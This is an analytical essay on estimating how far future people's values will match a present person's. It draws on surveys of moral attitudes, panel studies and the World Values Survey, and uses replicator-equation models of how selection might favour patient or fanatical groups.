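Participants in another experiment imagined adding one person to a world of a million people who felt neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as no change, they rated adding a blissful person at 5.06 and adding a miserable person at 3.08, so suffering counted no more than happiness in these ratings. By contrast, the Center for Reducing Suffering cites research in which people would press a button to create a new world only if it had at least about 100 happy people for each unhappy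 one.

The apparent weight of suffering ranges from 1 to about 100, depending on the question. Some of that range may reflect a real moral distinction between judging a world and causing one to exist, but it would be rash to take any single figure as what people value. The range also matters more for some decisions than for others. A person who gives suffering a weight of 1.6 and a person who gives it a weight of 100 would both choose a world where everyone is happy, so their difference wouldn't matter if future technology could provide one. They would disagree about creating a new settlement where 5% of people will be miserable and the rest will be as happy as those people are miserable. Per inhabitant, the first person scores it at 0.95 − 0.05 × 1.6, or 0.87, and the second at 0.95 − 0.05 × 100, or about −4.

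People disagree more plainly about population size. Christiano thinks that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the economist Dean Spears asked people to rank a population of ten billion against one of "many more". Only 46% thought the larger population better when everyone led an excellent life, and only 35% when everyone led a good one. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. If those answers reflect what people really want, most of them would choose not to create much of what Christiano considers most valuable. That is a large loss by his standard, and surveys about kindness to strangers would not detect it.

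They may not reflect that, however. Some participants' comments showed worry about overpopulation, and Spears had not specified how many "many more" was. In their own experiments, Caviola and colleagues found that participants cared about both total and average happiness. Because they cared about the average, participants even approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world, provided that the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else. They preferred the higher total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Since a short prompt could shift their answers, those answers are a poor guide to what they would want after years of thought.

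### Digital minds and animals

Surveys about digital minds ask people to judge beings that may not exist yet. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on a survey of American opinion about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, which collected 3,500 responses across one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. They found more moral concern for AI than they had expected. About 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning it. The Sentience Institute, the research group behind the survey, reports lower support for banning its development, 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Question wording may explain the difference. The institute recruited its samples to match the census on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income.

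People may support a ban for different reasons, not all of them hostile to digital minds. One person may fear AI, another may think the machines would suffer, and a third may think only living things should have feelings. The first might welcome digital minds if someone proved them safe, and the second if someone proved them happy. The third would refuse in either case, and would consider a galaxy of contented digital minds a mistake. If Ana knows only that all three support the ban, she learns almost nothing about how much her values overlap with those of any of them.

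People's behaviour towards animals provides evidence that attitude surveys might miss. Forethought notes that meat consumption has risen vastly and that more than 70 billion land animals now die in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. The people who buy the meat may still object to how the animals live. Habit, price and a lack of information in the supermarket also affect what they buy, and a cheap substitute might change their purchases without changing their values. To find out whether they care, researchers have to design a survey that removes those influences and ask what people would give up for the sake of animal welfare alone.

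### A sample questionnaire

The six questions below apply these lessons. Before the first question, the interviewer asks respondents to imagine the world a thousand years from now, when disease and poverty are gone and nobody they know is still alive. Respondents may answer "I have no view" to any question.

| Question | Disagreement it would reveal |
|---|---|
| You must divide a gift between two equally well-off communities, one descended from people in your country and one from people elsewhere. How do you divide it? | Whether group loyalty survives at a great distance, and how strong it is |
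| Everyone could live in constant bliss with few wishes left, or achieve what they most want and feel only moderately happy. Which world is better? | Pleasure against satisfied preferences |
| Two worlds are equally happy and have ample space and resources. One has two billion people and the other four billion. Is either better? | Whether extra happy lives add value |
| A world will hold 1,000 people, each either happy or unhappy to exactly the same degree. How many must be happy for it to be better that the world exists? | How much more suffering counts than happiness |
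| People live equally well in two worlds. In one, billions of animals also live in pain. What share of their income, if any, should people give up to end it? | Whether animals count for their own sake, and how much |
| People could fix your answers to these questions permanently, or leave them open to later generations who will know more and may disagree with you. Which should they do? | Whether people want reflection even when it might go against them |

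A random half of respondents should get the fifth question with digital minds in place of animals. After each answer, the interviewer should change one fact and ask again. For example, if a respondent prefers the smaller population, the interviewer can ask whether they would still prefer it if crowding were impossible. If they change their mind, they first chose the smaller population as a means of avoiding crowding.

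These questions improve on a poll about policy, but some people will still say what sounds good. Cappelen and colleagues tested something close to this by asking half their respondents what they thought was morally right and the other half what they would do. The average share for the closer person differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two groups. This suggests that most people who favour their own think they are right to, but it does not rule out that both groups were trying to look good. The researchers also found that, within a country, giving a stranger half rather than nothing was associated with a six-percentage-point higher chance of having helped a stranger in the past month. This link between answers and behaviour is weak, and nobody can run the equivalent check on a question about the year 3000. Ana could at least attach a present cost to some answers, such as a real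 donation.

Other respondents will invent an opinion on the spot. The best defence is to ask the same question twice, some weeks apart and with the wording reversed, and to treat anyone whose answers conflict as having no settled view. Confused respondents can also appear to hold firm views, even when the question is simple. In the money survey, 11% of decisions gave the stranger more than the closer person. The more these respondents gave the stranger, the less likely they were to have helped a stranger, which suggested that many of them, or their interviewers, had mixed up the two recipients. The researchers therefore reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents, and most of their results barely changed. The more unfamiliar questions in the table would probably produce more such errors and offer fewer ways to catch them.

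The choice of sample matters as much as the wording of the questions. Most of the evidence about population size and suffering, and all of the evidence about digital minds described here, comes from online panels of Americans, so nobody knows whether people in Lagos or Chengdu would give similar answers. The reversal in the effect of education is a reason not to assume they would. Even a perfectly representative sample of the world's population would count everyone equally, whereas value overlap weights people by power. Interviewers should therefore record respondents' wealth, office and occupation so that researchers can reweight the results.

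## Measuring how values change over time

A survey of what people want now can include Ana's neighbours, but most of the people who will control the far future are not yet alive. To judge how much they will agree with her, she needs to know how quickly values change and whether the changes accumulate or cancel out.

### Where change comes from

Suppose polls show that support for protecting farm animals in a country rose from 40% to 54% in twenty years. Some adults may have changed their minds. The young people who came of age may also care more about animals than the old people who died. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement* (a cohort is everyone born in the same period). Or an event such as a food scandal may have changed everyone's views at once, which sociologists call a *period effect*.

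An invented example shows why these are hard to tell apart. Of 1,000 adults, 400 support protection. Over twenty years, 300 of the adults die, including 90 supporters, and 300 young adults replace them, including 195 supporters. Among the 700 survivors, the number of supporters rises from 310 to 345. Of the 140 extra supporters, 105 seem to come from replacement and 35 from changes of mind. But the polls fit two explanations of the survivors' five-point rise equally well. If a scandal caused the rise, it probably raised support among the newcomers by five points too, so the scandal accounts for 50 of the extra supporters and replacement for only 90. If the survivors changed because people grow kinder to animals as they age, the newcomers were too young to have changed in this way, and the original split is right.

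*Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey, 2023) describes the general problem of estimating three effects (age, period and cohort) from only two independent variables. There are only two because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. If each effect is linear, a researcher can add any number to the slopes for age and cohort, subtract the same number from the slope for period, and get exactly the same predictions.

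Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, argued that the algebra allows a researcher to separate ageing from cohort replacement, although not to estimate all three effects. From 178 questions repeated between 1975 and 2008 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, he inferred that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change and that ageing seldom mattered. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends among U.S. Households*, compared 43 attitudes in the mid-1970s and the late 2000s. He found that replacement had pushed Americans in a liberal direction while period effects had pushed them mildly the other way. Poll totals alone would have shown only the net effect.

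### Following the same people

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by interviewing the same people several times, in what they call a panel study. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which each person answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. They compared two models of how people arrive at an answer. In the *active updating* model, whatever influences a person becomes part of their outlook and stays there until something else changes it:

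*new answer = last answer + new influence*

In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a baseline that formed before the study began, and new influences wear off:

*new answer = baseline + temporary influence*

Researchers can use the third interview to tell the models apart. If people update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does, because it is more recent. If their views are settled, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

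Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, and only weak signs on most of the others. For instance, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If these changes had all been errors or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview. Since 147 did, Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of only about 18 lasting changes of mind, less than 1% of the sample. By the same method, they found lasting change in no more than 5% of people on any question.

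Among the exceptions, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey connect with the issue's prominence in those years. Changes also lasted longer in behaviour that other people help sustain, such as going to church. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, the only evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under.

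Their method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone the same way, because the model's constant term absorbs it. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) partly addresses this by reanalysing the panels with models that can include such a shift. Models of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 tests, and models of active updating in 16%. In 83% of the tests, even a model with no updating and no change in the average answer fitted acceptably.

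But four years is a short time. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, found strong evidence that adults change lastingly, though by little compared with the stable differences between them. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change in Lersch's data at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). At that pace, someone who kept changing in the same direction would move about a third of a standard deviation in fifty years of adult life. In their own analysis of 609 questions from five rich countries, change during the study accounted for an average of less than 10% of the systematic variation in people's answers.

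These results disagree less than they seem to. Adults' values change a little on most things, and most lasting change in a society probably comes from new people. So Ana can take little comfort in the stability of adults, because her neighbours could keep their values until they die and still leave the country to children who share few of them.

### Forty years of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey questions a new sample in each wave, so it follows countries rather than individuals. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used it to test whether national cultures have been growing more alike. Their data cover 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 values questions asked in all seven waves, converted every answer to a 0-to-1 scale, and averaged the answers for each country.

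For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in every wave, which rises when countries move apart. They also measured how far each country was from the global median. For example, if a country averages 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work and the median is 0.55, its distance on that question is 0.02. Both measures rose over time, and countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions.

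Countries diverged most on seven questions: whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether it is important for children to learn obedience. From the first wave to the last, the spread of country averages grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis listed obedience among the important qualities for a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

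Across all 40 questions, the change was much smaller than these examples suggest. A country's average distance from the median grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. The divergence also slowed. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s and the 2010s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. The group needs to be fixed because the survey has added countries over the years, and a more varied set could look like divergence even if nobody's values had changed.

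They also concluded that values had converged within regions. The standardised association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. This evidence is weaker than that for global divergence. The association could rise because distant countries' values moved apart, even if neighbours' values became no more alike. The first-wave estimate is also based on only 11 countries, compared with 52 for the seventh.

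The evidence for regional convergence is stronger in Europe. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) compared surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union had moved towards Western European values. They also found that a new gap had opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours.

These averages have limits for Ana's purposes. They give Iceland and India equal weight, and they mostly concern family, religion and personal conduct rather than the far future. They also leave out disagreement within countries. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in that disagreement, and it made up most of the variation in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues.

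### Does development push everyone the same way?

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel give the best-known account of values changing in a common direction across societies. In their view, people turn from traditional and religious values to secular ones as their society industrialises. When it then moves to a knowledge-based economy, they care less about survival and more about self-expression. Welzel uses the term *emancipative values* for an emphasis on freedom of choice and equality of opportunity, which he expects to grow once people feel secure. If they are right, poorer countries should follow richer ones as they develop, and someone with liberal values could hope that more people will come to share them.

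Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada with Hong Kong. Income per person was about $25,000 in both places in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over that period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30, although both moved in the direction that Inglehart and Welzel would predict. Countries' values can therefore diverge while moving in the same direction, if some move faster than others. Jackson and Medvedev cite an earlier comparison of 18 countries that did find a worldwide shift towards the values typical of rich Western societies.

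However, a difference in speed does not explain everything. On the seven most divergent questions, average responses became more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth changed values in the West without having the same effect in most other places. Alternatively, the effect may be delayed. If values change mostly as younger generations replace older ones, then in a country that became rich in 2000, only one generation has so far grown up in wealth, and surveys still include many people who grew up poor.

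Politics may also stop or reverse the trend. Akaliyski and Welzel expected emancipative values to weaken in Russia and Turkey, although output per person there had more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011. They argue that rulers in countries without a Western religious tradition have built a separate identity by rejecting values associated with the West. Welzel gives identity this large role even though his own theory puts security and prosperity first.

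Observers disagree about whether divergence is bad news. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* calls it mildly good news, because large changes in rich Western countries have not spread everywhere. But it adds that the world's elites are probably closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. The next evidence should come from the World Values Survey's eighth wave, which the survey dates to 2024–2026. If the delay explanation is right, the values of younger people in the countries that grew rich recently should be diverging from those of their elders.

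### The argument from moral progress

Many people draw an optimistic conclusion from a longer stretch of history. Over the last few centuries, much of the world abandoned slavery, extended civil rights and began to treat women more equally. If people made these changes because they became wiser, we might expect people to keep improving, and future generations to hold values that we would accept if we were wiser too.

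Forethought considers this only a weak argument, partly because we got our values from the same history we are judging, which guarantees a trend towards them. If a society's values took one random step each generation, with no tendency to improve, someone looking back from the end would still find that earlier generations came steadily closer to their own view. If each step added one unit to the average squared distance, that distance from the society's present values would have been ten units ten generations ago, five units five generations ago, and zero now. People in 1700 could have looked back and seen the same progress towards the values of 1700. From now on, the average squared distance from our values would grow as fast as it used to shrink.

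Even a real trend may have causes that will not last. Forethought raises the possibility that modern values are partly a historical accident. They might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies. In that case they could lose their advantage in an economy where human labour has no value, which Forethought expects advanced AI to bring about. Or countries may have conformed because doing so brought benefits through trade and peace.

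People also tend to leave out changes that count against progress. Total utilitarians might regret the move to smaller families. Forethought estimates that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. A utilitarian could also object to the rise in imprisonment. People with other moral views would list different losses, so a person's estimate of past progress depends on which standard they use and how hard they look for counterexamples.

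Some changes in values have support that does not come from modern opinion. Enslaved people resisted slavery when the prevailing view was against them, so we do not need modern values to know that it wronged them. Those who kept women out of universities often claimed that women could not do the work, and women later proved them wrong. In such cases, the people affected gave evidence against the old view, or its justification proved false, so anyone who already cared about suffering or truth had a reason to change their mind. It is much harder to find independent support for Australians placing less importance on obedience, or for Pakistanis placing more.

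This reply works for particular changes, and it shows that societies can correct serious moral mistakes. But it also suggests that correction will be slow where the victims cannot or do not protest. As Forethought notes, the victims of discrimination and cruelty drove much of past progress by persuading, protesting and striking. Chickens cannot do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who never come to exist cannot object to that. If Ana cares most about such beings, the history of civil rights gives her less reason for hope than it gives someone who cares mainly about how adult humans treat each other.

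The panel studies do not show whether better arguments produced the changes. If persuasion had gradually changed adults' views on most issues, we might expect more adults to have changed their minds permanently. Attitudes toward gay rights fit this pattern best, but Kiley and Vaisey point out that they also fit a theory that the public follows elite opinion. Young people may form their values by weighing arguments or by copying the people around them, and a survey of adults would produce the same results either way.

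### Can anyone forecast the next change?

Social scientists have a poor record of forecasting social change, even over short periods. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments held during the pandemic on subjects including political polarisation, ideological preferences and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams received past data and submitted monthly forecasts for a year. On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a series would return to its historical average, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams that had expertise in the subject or used simpler models did better. The year may have been an unfair test because it was turbulent, but a forecast for the next century would have to allow for many such years.

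People may also misjudge how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in future. The paper concluded that people underestimate their future change. But the gap could also arise if people exaggerate how much they have changed, and the small lasting changes in the panel studies give some support to that explanation, at least for social and political attitudes. Either way, Ana should not rely on her neighbours' assurances about what they will value in old age.

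Forecasters can do better when they know the mechanism behind a change. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis's study of 42 American attitudes between 1972 and 1989, found that people born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than those born before them. It predicted that cohort replacement would therefore push the country in a liberal direction less strongly than before. Two decades later, Davis found that replacement was still pushing in a liberal direction, but he argued that the process behind the long-term trend was slowly weakening. The forecast worked because the people whose views would matter were already adults, so nobody can make the same kind of forecast for a cohort whose grandparents have not yet been born.

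### What remains after ten generations

For longer periods, we can at least calculate what different assumptions imply. Suppose a researcher scores many societies on how much weight their people give to animals, and each generation's scores correlate at 0.9 with the next generation's. A correlation of 1 means that the parents' scores predict the children's perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. If each generation learns only from the one before it, and the correlation stays the same, the correlations multiply. After ten generations, or about three hundred years, the correlation with the starting point is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If successive generations correlate at 0.99 instead, it is about 0.90.

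A small error in measuring the correlation between one generation's values and the next's can greatly change the long-run forecast. If that correlation is 0.9, the correlation with present values halves in under seven generations, while at 0.99 it takes about 69. If a survey cannot distinguish 0.9 from 0.99, its results are consistent both with a future that closely resembles the present and with one that soon loses most of the resemblance.

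The multiplication assumes that older influences fade as new ones replace them. The result is different if each society's values keep returning to a stable average of its own, set perhaps by its religion or institutions. This is the settled dispositions model applied to societies instead of individuals. Successive generations might still correlate at only 0.9, because each one departs from the average in its own way. But the departures are temporary and do not accumulate, so the correlation is still 0.9 after ten generations or a hundred.

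Values may also drift without fading or returning, as in the active updating model, where each generation keeps everything it inherited and adds an influence of its own. If the first step again gives a correlation of 0.9 and later influences are the same size, the correlation with the starting values is about 0.55 after ten generations. This is higher than when old influences fade, but societies keep moving further apart.

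| How values change | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old influences fade, 0.9 per step | 0.90 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 |
| Old influences fade, 0.99 per step | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Influences accumulate without fading | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Each society returns to its own average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Testing whether values return to a stable average requires data from at least three generations. If the values of grandparents and grandchildren also correlate at 0.9, societies are returning to stable averages. If the correlation is nearer 0.8, new influences are lasting. The World Values Survey covers about forty years, which is too short for this test. The panel studies cannot replace it, because the baseline that keeps a person's values steady disappears when that person dies.

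Whether values stay near a stable average probably depends on the value. Akaliyski and Welzel think that norms with religious origins can survive in a society's institutions after most people stop practising the religion, which would help keep values near such an average. On the other hand, over 40% of American adults supported a legal ban on interracial marriage in 1972, but thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question, and nothing in its data suggests that support was returning.

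Ana also cannot read her value overlap directly from a correlation. If every society came to care half as much about animals, the correlation would stay at 1, but she would lose much of what she wanted. If her values are unusual today, random change could even bring other people closer to them.

She can apply the same arithmetic to agreement. Suppose everyone now agrees with her completely on the ten moral questions introduced earlier, and agreement on each shrinks by 1% per generation. After ten generations, agreement on each question is still about 0.90, but if value multiplies across the questions, her overlap is only about 0.37. If agreement on each question instead fell once to 0.99 and then held steady, her overlap would stay at about 0.90.

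## Estimating whose values will carry weight

How much Ana's values overlap with those of future decision-makers depends on who holds power as well as on what people value. A population could keep today's mix of values and still make a very different future if one group came to own most of the land, money and machines. So Ana has to estimate how values will drift from one generation to the next, who will have influence in the long run, and whether those people's values will be closer to hers than the average person's are.

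### Why patience might win

*Why might the future be good?* argues that competition need not eliminate kindness over time and leave the world to those best at looking after themselves, although many people expect it to. Suppose Ana wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spends everything she has on making people happy now while he expands, she will end up with little influence. She would do better to gather resources as he does, or to join with others to stop him, and to spend what she has later. Anyone who cares what the far future contains has the same reasons to survive, defend themselves and acquire resources. While they are all doing so, competition does not favour one set of long-run values over another.

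Competition favors people who care about the far future over people who don't. Christiano gives three examples. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own much of the wealth. People who care about the future may try to influence it by having more children. And people who care what government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence on that rather than on today's disputes. He expects that, if selection works efficiently, the people who now care about the year 3000 will have the most influence over what happens then. He calls this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future.

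Crawford points out that one person can have both short-term and long-term values, and that Christiano's claim is about the values rather than the people who hold them, so the argument does not require a separate class of far-sighted people. A widow might spend nine tenths of her savings on herself and leave the rest to protect a forest. A century later, only the forest money would still have any effect. If this happens everywhere, the long-run preferences of ordinary people will outlast their other wishes, which is why Christiano cares so much about what those preferences are.

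### What has to be true first

History does not look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely choose by working backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives that bring rewards soon, so the animals that multiplied were those that wanted food, mates and territory for their own sake. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value growth in itself expand aggressively, while those that need it only as a means find it much harder to expand without compromising their values.

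The second explanation is that people cannot copy their values into their children. A patient woman may build a fortune and leave it to a son who spends it. Selection can only act on traits that parents reliably pass to their children, and parents have not reliably passed on patience on behalf of a particular cause.

Selection will favour patience only if people build organisations or machines that can pursue distant goals effectively, and each generation can pass on its values accurately. Christiano thinks accurate transmission of values may be the most fundamental change that machine intelligence would bring, because its makers could set the next generation's values directly. He also acknowledges that other things could prevent such selection, perhaps indefinitely.

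*Long Views Are Coming*, a post on Overcoming Bias, also predicts that competition will produce longer planning. Predators plan over a short part of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for winter and seed for spring, and organisations now manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at much longer ones. These steps suggest a trend, but there are very few of them, and planning for the year 3000 would be a far bigger step than any of them.

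A reader commenting on Christiano's post listed three unstated assumptions: people will build systems with stable, far-sighted values before much more evolution has taken place; they will give those systems the altruistic values people have now; and the systems will be able to outcompete rivals without such values, or at least survive among them. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. He put the probability that people would manage it above 50% but below 90%, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome. The reader doubted that, since many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs that mix rules of thumb and might not care much about distant outcomes.

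On the third assumption, Christiano replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that the stable systems people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs. This seems the more serious worry, because Christiano's argument shows that far-sighted values don't handicap an agent that is otherwise as capable as its rivals, but gives no reason to think the first agents with stable values will be that capable.

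### How long selection takes

Crawford turns the argument into a model using the *replicator equation*, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of competing types change. A group's share of the population rises if the group grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly:

*dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)*

Here *xᵢ* is the share of group *i*, *fᵢ* is its growth rate, and *f̄* is the groups' average growth rate, weighted by their shares. Growth can come from births or conversions. If we weight people by their influence, it can also come from wealth or office.

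Crawford begins with two groups. One consists of people who care strongly about the future and roughly share Christiano's values, and the other of people who care mainly about the short term. With constant growth rates, the equation has a simple solution for the ratio between the two shares:

*ratio after t steps = starting ratio × e^(difference in growth rates × t)*

Suppose the patient group starts at 1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99, and grows at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else grows at 1. After five steps its ratio is about 12 times as large, which gives it 11% of the population. After ten steps it is about 148 times as large, which gives it 60%. These results match Crawford's.

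Crawford's other example does not match his equation. In it, the patient group grows at 1.1 against 1, and he reports that it makes up 5% of the population within seven steps. By the equation, it has only about 2% at step seven and reaches 5% after about 17 steps. The error matters because a small advantage is more plausible than a large one. Crawford does not specify the length of a step. If a step is a generation of thirty years, the group takes about five hundred years to reach 5%, rather than two hundred, and 46 generations, or nearly 1,400 years, to reach half the population.

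The number of generations a group needs to grow from 1% to half is about 4.6 divided by its growth advantage per generation. To get there within Christiano's thousand years, it would need an advantage of about 0.14 in every generation. An advantage of 0.01 would take almost fourteen thousand years.

### When other patient people want something else

Selection for patience is different from selection for altruism. In the surveys by Falk and colleagues, a country's average patience was practically unrelated to its average altruism. Crawford's main objection is that religious fanatics, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists have also cared a great deal about the future, and Christiano would think a future they shaped was bad.

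To show what this could do, Crawford adds a hostile patient group to the model. It starts at 0.2% and grows at 1.8, while Ana's allies again start at 1% and grow at 1.5, and everyone else grows at 1. Solving the equation gives these shares:

| Step | Ana's patient allies | Hostile patient group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
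| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | under 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 1% |

For the first five steps, Ana would probably think things were going well, because her allies' share grows tenfold and is still larger than the hostile group's. The hostile group overtakes them between steps five and six. Her allies' share peaks at about 20% shortly after step eight. It then declines, even though their growth never slows, because the average growth rate has risen above theirs.

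We can use these shares as the weights in Ana's overlap. Suppose value adds up across resources, and each unit is worth 1 to her if her allies hold it, 0.05 if the short-sighted majority holds it, and nothing if the hostile group holds it. Her overlap is then about 0.22 at step eight and about 0.01 by step twenty. If the hostile group's use of resources is instead as bad as her own would be good, her overlap is already about −0.22 at step eight, when her allies are near their peak.

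Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster than Ana's allies forever. He considers another case in which the allies start at 5% of the population and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups of equal size make up the other 95%. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 for one step, while the other nine grow at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the allies, but each averages only 0.92, so the allies hold about 95% of the population after one full round of ten steps. Each group's long-run share therefore depends on its average growth rate, including its bad periods.

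His historical examples seem to fit the second case better. Nazism spread very quickly, then lost a war and almost all of its power within a few years. But a group that grows in bursts can still do permanent harm if it gets a chance to make its position irreversible during one of them.

Crawford considers several reasons to expect Ana's allies to do better on average. Impartial concern for others may appeal to more people than fanaticism does, and people who have it may be closer to the forefront of technology, reason more carefully and be more willing to compromise. He replies that fanatical movements offer identity and simple explanations, which attract people in times of fear, and that they can learn to use new technology or arise among the people who develop it. They are also readier to seize power by force and silence opponents, so they can be dangerous with few followers. He concludes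 that we have no principled way to assign probabilities to the growth rates. That is probably right for the distant future, though he notes that surveys of people's values and wealth could give a reasonable estimate of the groups' present sizes and influence.

### Caution and short-sighted power

Even without fanatics, Crawford doubts that patient people will have more influence than short-sighted ones. Someone who cares about the whole future has more to lose from a mistake. If she is also aware of how little she knows about the consequences of her actions, and about what she would value on reflection, she will hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible. A person with short-term goals doesn't have these worries, and may change institutions for his own benefit in ways that last for generations. Crawford gives the example of Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate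 agreement, which could have had large long-term effects whether or not Trump thought about them.

One reply is that most of the patient strategies in Christiano's argument, such as saving money, raising children and serving on committees for decades, don't require recklessness. Caution may even help by preventing ruinous losses. Caution is a greater disadvantage if influence depends on a few decisive moments when whoever acts first wins.

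Another reply is that affecting the future is different from steering it. A politician who reshapes a court system to escape prosecution affects people a century later, but he has no goal for them, and nobody continues his project after he dies. People who have such goals can spend decades repairing or exploiting what he left behind. But they can't do that with an extinct species or a lost war, so the reply works only for effects that people can later undo.

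Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, doubts that thinking about events a million years from now would help anyone displace corporations, armies and rich families, which are highly strategic even though they look less far ahead. He does accept that far-sighted altruists could survive competition and that patient investors will do well. If advanced AI becomes the main source of power, he expects today's rich to invest in the companies that build it and try to influence its values.

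He also points out that selfish people may become patient. Someone who expects to live for billions of years, or expects her children to, has as much reason as any altruist to care about the distant future. Christiano had said that preferences about what happens to oneself would disappear, at least if we understand personal identity narrowly. If long lives become possible, those preferences could survive selection for patience, and much of the future could go to private use.

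Tomasik distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because people can easily construct equally convincing arguments for the opposite conclusion. He initially guesses that the balance between egoism and altruism will resemble the balance among powerful people today. He considers some of them fairly altruistic and many mildly altruistic but mostly self-serving. Ana can therefore use the present values of the rich and powerful as a fallback estimate whenever she doubts that selection will have time to work.

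### Births and conversions

Religious rules about having children are the simplest example of selection on values. Tomasik contrasts Catholicism, which forbids birth control, with the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children. Such a sect can last only as long as it attracts converts. But he thinks evolutionary pressure on human values is otherwise small at present, even though values keep changing.

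A high birth rate increases a group's influence only if enough of the children stay in the group. Suppose a country has 500 religious couples who average three children each and 500 secular couples who average one and a half. The next generation then contains 1,500 children from religious homes and 750 from secular ones. If 10% of the children from religious homes leave the faith and nobody joins it, the religious outnumber the secular by 1,350 to 900. If 25% leave, the two groups are equal, and if 40% leave, the secular outnumber the religious by 1,350 to 900.

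Ana can't tell from fertility data alone who will have influence. She also needs to know how many children keep their parents' values, and researchers would have to follow families for decades to find out. Davis's work on American attitudes gives a rough indication. He found that younger generations pushed the country in a liberal direction as they replaced older ones. If conservative parents had more children than liberal ones in those years, the difference was too small to offset how far children moved away from their parents' views.

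The groups that have worked hardest to keep their members may not be the ones Ana would choose. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, another post on Overcoming Bias, observes that human alliances seldom seem to accept short-term losses for long-run gains. The clearest exception it finds is religious and ideological groups, which teach the young, preach to possible converts and discourage members from leaving. It adds that farming-era alliances arguably also looked to the long run when they promoted fertility and war. If selection already favors patience, it may be favoring people who want to save souls or defeat a rival nation.

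### Saving and inheritance

The same post suggests why most people are not more patient. A child shares only half of a parent's genes, so evolution should lead parents to value a benefit to the child about half as much as one to themselves. Wealth that doubles each generation would exactly offset this. Doubling over thirty years takes a return of about 2.3% a year, which the post describes as a fair approximation to actual rates of return.

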